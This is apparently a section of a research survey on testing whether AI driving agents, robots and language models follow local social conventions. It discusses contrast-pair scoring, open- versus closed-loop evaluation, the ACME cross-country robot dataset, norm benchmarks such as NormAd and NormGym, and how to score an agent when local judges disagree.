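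A stricter test counts a pair only if the agent gets both halves right. An agent that always does the same thing scores 0%, and one that randomly chooses one action with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The table compares four agents that all handle the shared scenes perfectly. The third tosses a coin whenever the towns disagree.

| What the agent learned from | Town A (%) | Town B (%) | Average (%) | Pairs with both halves right (%) |
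|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A only | 100 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Town B only | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Both, without knowing which was which | 90 | 90 | 90 | 25 |
| Both, knowing which was which | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first three agents have the same average but need different remedies. A full test would score agents from each training locale in every test locale. If an agent trained in town A did badly in both towns, its problem would be driving in general rather than local custom. The test should also include a town where no agent has trained, and score each agent there after it has watched zero, one, two and five encounters.

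Besides contrast pairs, a test needs a separate score for scenes where the two towns' customs agree. An agent that did the opposite of town A's custom in every town B scene would get all the pairs right but fail every scene where the towns agree. Irrelevant changes are also useful. In NormGym, the simulated community with hidden rules, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, meaningless habit. The model never treated the habit as the rule, but its score fell on two of the eight rules.

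With 20 contrast pairs, an agent that guessed would get both halves right in five pairs on average, and in ten or more pairs only about 1.4% of the time. But if all 20 pairs are versions of the hill street scene, they test only one convention. Showing that an agent adapts to local customs in general requires testing it on many different customs.

Models can score much lower when they have to judge both items in a matched pair correctly. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the two images in each pair differ only in a detail that matters locally. For example, one image shows a guest in Japan giving a plate with four fish on it, which is offensive because "four" sounds like "death" in Japanese, and the other shows a plate with three. Models had to decide whether each image followed a norm, broke one or did neither. The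 best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 55.8 out of 100 on single images but got both images right in only 25.3% of pairs, where guessing would get 11%. Each pair varies the behaviour within one country, but a test of local conventions about who goes first also needs pairs that show the same behaviour in different places.

### Recordings, simulators and people

In an *open-loop* test, the agent faces recorded behaviour that can't react to it, while in a *closed-loop* test its partners do react. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they use recordings of real local drivers. However, the usual score, the distance between the agent's path and the recorded one, can rank an agent higher even if it follows local conventions less well.

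Suppose the recorded driver goes through the gap at 5 metres per second and an agent goes through at 4. Over four seconds, the agent's average error is 2 metres. In another scene, the recorded driver stops and waits, but a second agent creeps 1.5 metres too far and blocks the gap, so its error is never more than 1.5 metres. The second agent gets the better score, although only the first did what the custom required.

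*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that such distances don't reliably predict how well a planner drives in a closed-loop simulator. Newer open-loop scores predict this better. Multiplying the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90). But eight planners is a small sample, and none of the three scores depends on whose turn it was to go.

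The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the structure of the tests. An open-loop test puts the agent only in situations that the human driver got into, and it often penalises sensible alternatives to what that driver did. A closed-loop result depends on the simulator. The survey recommends using at least one test of each kind.

When a simulator is used to test local conventions, its main weakness is how the simulated people behave. If simulated drivers always brake to avoid a crash, an agent that never gives way will get through every time. In the benchmarks that Francis and colleagues review, most simulated pedestrians follow general rules for reaching a goal without bumping into anyone. One simulator makes some of them curious, fearful or aggressive, but these traits don't determine which side a pedestrian should pass on. A simulator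 of the hill street needs drivers fitted to recordings from each town, some visitors with the opposite habit and a few drivers who don't react at all. Before using it to test an agent, engineers should check that its town B drivers wait as often as real ones do.

Only trials with people can show how local people respond to the agent itself. Researchers can observe natural behaviour in the field, but they can't repeat an encounter exactly. They can do so in a laboratory, although people behave differently when they know they are in a study. Francis and colleagues therefore suggest a cycle in which researchers find common problems in the field, turn each into a defined scenario and use it for controlled experiments. A *scenario card* describes the layout, the goals of the robot and the people, the ideal outcome and the possible failures.

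A test scenario's ideal outcome can build in a convention without anyone noticing. In one list of scenarios, a robot entering a room lets a person out first, and a robot leaving a room goes before the person coming in. Both outcomes give priority to whoever is leaving. That may be right in most places, but in a test of local conventions, people from each place should decide the ideal outcome.

### Robots in five countries

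*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest dataset for comparing how robots move among people in different countries. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Germany and Spain recorded 29.35 hours from seven types of robot (the paper also gives a count of five "distinct" types). People steered the robots by remote control or by walking with them. Overhead cameras recorded another 43.5 hours of pedestrians.

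The overhead recordings show that pedestrians at the German and American sites mostly passed each other on the right. At the sites in Singapore and Japan, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less clearly in narrow ones. This difference could supply real contrast pairs for which side to take, but not for who goes first. The dataset also has 864 tags for narrow corridors and 306 for doorways or lifts. Someone may have had to wait at these places, but the tags don't record who had priority or whether passers-by thought the robot had behaved properly.

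Marpally and colleagues used the data to test how well two existing navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, could predict where the human operator would steer next. The table shows the models' average error at the end of the predicted path, in metres, on ACME and two older datasets.

| Model | SCAND | MuSoHu | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| NoMaD | 0.79 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

Both models did well on SCAND because they had trained on it. ACME was no harder for them than MuSoHu, which suggests that they had trouble with unfamiliar data in general. Five models that predict pedestrians' paths also did worse on ACME than on the older recordings they had trained on. The newest, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 metres on the older recordings and 0.31 metres on ACME, where its error for people who were moving was 0.54 metres.

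None of this shows how well a model transfers between countries. The errors are for the whole dataset, and ACME's sites may be busier or more varied than the older ones. The tests are also open-loop, and *Closing the Loop* (2025) warns against assuming that a motion-prediction model with good open-loop scores will help a vehicle drive well. The scoring would also hide a model's failure to learn local custom, because each pedestrian model made 20 predictions per person and only the closest counted. A model that put ten predictions on the left and ten on the right would always have some on the correct side.

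A better use of ACME would be to train a model at sites where people pass on the right, test it where they pass on the left, and then do the reverse. Even then, the sites would differ in more than country. Seven are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum in Japan, where visitors walk slowly and stop to look at things. The Singapore and Bonn teams used robot dogs, while both Japanese teams used a wheeled suitcase that a person guided by hand.

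The teams in Japan used "Excuse me" much less often than the teams in Singapore and Spain used their robots' recorded phrases. This does not necessarily show a Japanese preference for quiet robots, because the Japanese operators walked beside their suitcase robot and were good at finding their way through crowds, while the other teams steered from a distance with less control.

The fairest comparison is probably between Carnegie Mellon in the United States and Keio in Japan, since both are universities and both used the suitcase. Together they have only 2.9 hours of robot data. To properly separate the effect of the country from the effect of the robot, the teams would have to exchange robots.

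### Does knowing a norm predict following it?

A written test costs much less to run than a trial on the street. In *NormAd* (2024), models read short stories about everyday etiquette and decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt may supply the local rule or only the country. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), Singh, Pathak and colleagues tested recent models on *NormAd*'s 2,615 stories from 75 countries. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the rule and 65.3% when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5% and 55.9%.

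Much of the drop comes from the test itself rather than from ignorance of local customs. In 30.5% of the stories, the right answer is "neither" because the supplied rule doesn't apply, and a model can't know that when the prompt leaves out the rule. Given only the country, Gemini got none of these stories right, so it must have got roughly 94% of the rest right. Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for whether a norm applies and whether the action conforms to it. A driver likewise needs to know both that cars going uphill customarily go first and that this doesn't matter where the road is wide enough for two cars.

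A useful check is to run the test both with and without the country's name. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 scored 59.2% on NormAd without the country's name and 53.7% with it, so the name can't have helped it much.

Video tests are closer to what a robot faces. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,853 questions about first-person videos for *EgoNormia*. For each question, a model picks the most appropriate next action from five, then the best reason for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at the time, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Newer models may do better. A pilot study in *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an answer option describing something that happened in the video. Models often chose it and their accuracy fell, but adding a random option did not have this effect. A driver who made this mistake at a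 narrow gap would drive forward because the other car was doing so.

Neither benchmark shows whether a model would follow the norm while doing another task. NormGym comes closer to testing this. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the errands' goals there but got through only just over half of its errands without a violation, so a test that counted only finished errands would have missed the problem. Even after being told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in about 9% of errands.

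Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the rules and tested it on others. After training only to judge whether other agents' actions broke a rule, the model still had a 0% success rate when it acted itself. After training in both judging and acting, it succeeded in 13.7% of runs, or about seven of 51. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can get better at recognising violations without committing fewer itself.

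A tester can check whether an agent's answers predict its behaviour by asking it about each convention and then putting it in a scene where the convention applies. The answers are a useful guide if the agent follows, say, 90% of the conventions it describes correctly and 50% of the others, but not if it follows 70% of both. *NormAct* (2026) similarly separates identifying a norm from acting on it. One model names the norm that applies, which it did correctly in 67.3% of 550 scenes, and a separate planner decides what to do, with its actions scored separately. Many driving policies can't answer questions, so a tester can judge them only by what they do.

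### When local people disagree

Suppose 70% of local drivers would go first in a given scene and 30% would wait. A test that treats the majority's choice as the right answer would give a perfect score to an agent that is certain every driver will go, even though the agent would be wrong about 30% of them.

It is better to ask the agent for a probability and score it against the full distribution of people's choices, much as TACT does for the timing of replies. If 70% of people make a given choice, an agent that predicts 70% gets an average squared-error penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that predicts 100% gets 0.30.

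Even if an agent accurately predicts how often local people take each action, it should choose an action they accept rather than choosing at random. That action may not be the most common one. Perhaps 70% would go first themselves, but 95% have no objection to a driver who waits. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) applies this idea to language by counting a reply as correct if it is within the range that people in the country accept. A tester can also compare the agent's choices with those of local drivers over many scenes. A fleet that always took the more common action would be much more uniform than the town's drivers, and might gradually change the custom.

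A split among judges can also mean that the tester has defined the locale too broadly. If half the judges say the climbing car goes first and half say the descending car does, the judges may all be unsure, or two neighbourhoods may have opposite customs. Showing each judge several similar scenes would help distinguish these cases, because people who have a custom will answer consistently.

Measuring how much local people disagree takes more judges than most benchmarks use. If 70% of 20 judges choose the same answer, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 judges, it is about 9. Yerukola and colleagues collected three judgements per pair and kept only pairs with a majority. Rezaei and colleagues used two validators per question and settled disagreements themselves. Both procedures give clearer answers, but they remove or hide the scenes where local people really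 differ.

Language models can't yet replace these judges. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four leading models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. The models greatly underestimated how much societies differ, and asking in the local language helped only modestly. A test with simulated judges would therefore tend to understate the differences between towns and give high scores to an agent that treats them all the same.

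### Customs the agent should refuse

A test shouldn't reward an agent for matching the local majority when the custom is unfair or dangerous. At a crosswalk, for example, an agent should pass only if it stops for Black and White pedestrians alike, even if local drivers don't.

Scenes in which a custom harms the people it puts last need a separate score. If they make up 2% of a test, an agent that fails all of them can still score 98%. The judges should include those people, and approval from everyone else shouldn't turn a failure into a pass. Each scene also needs a counterpart with a harmless custom, such as one where drivers give up their own turn to let someone through. Otherwise an agent that refused to follow any unfamiliar custom would get full marks.
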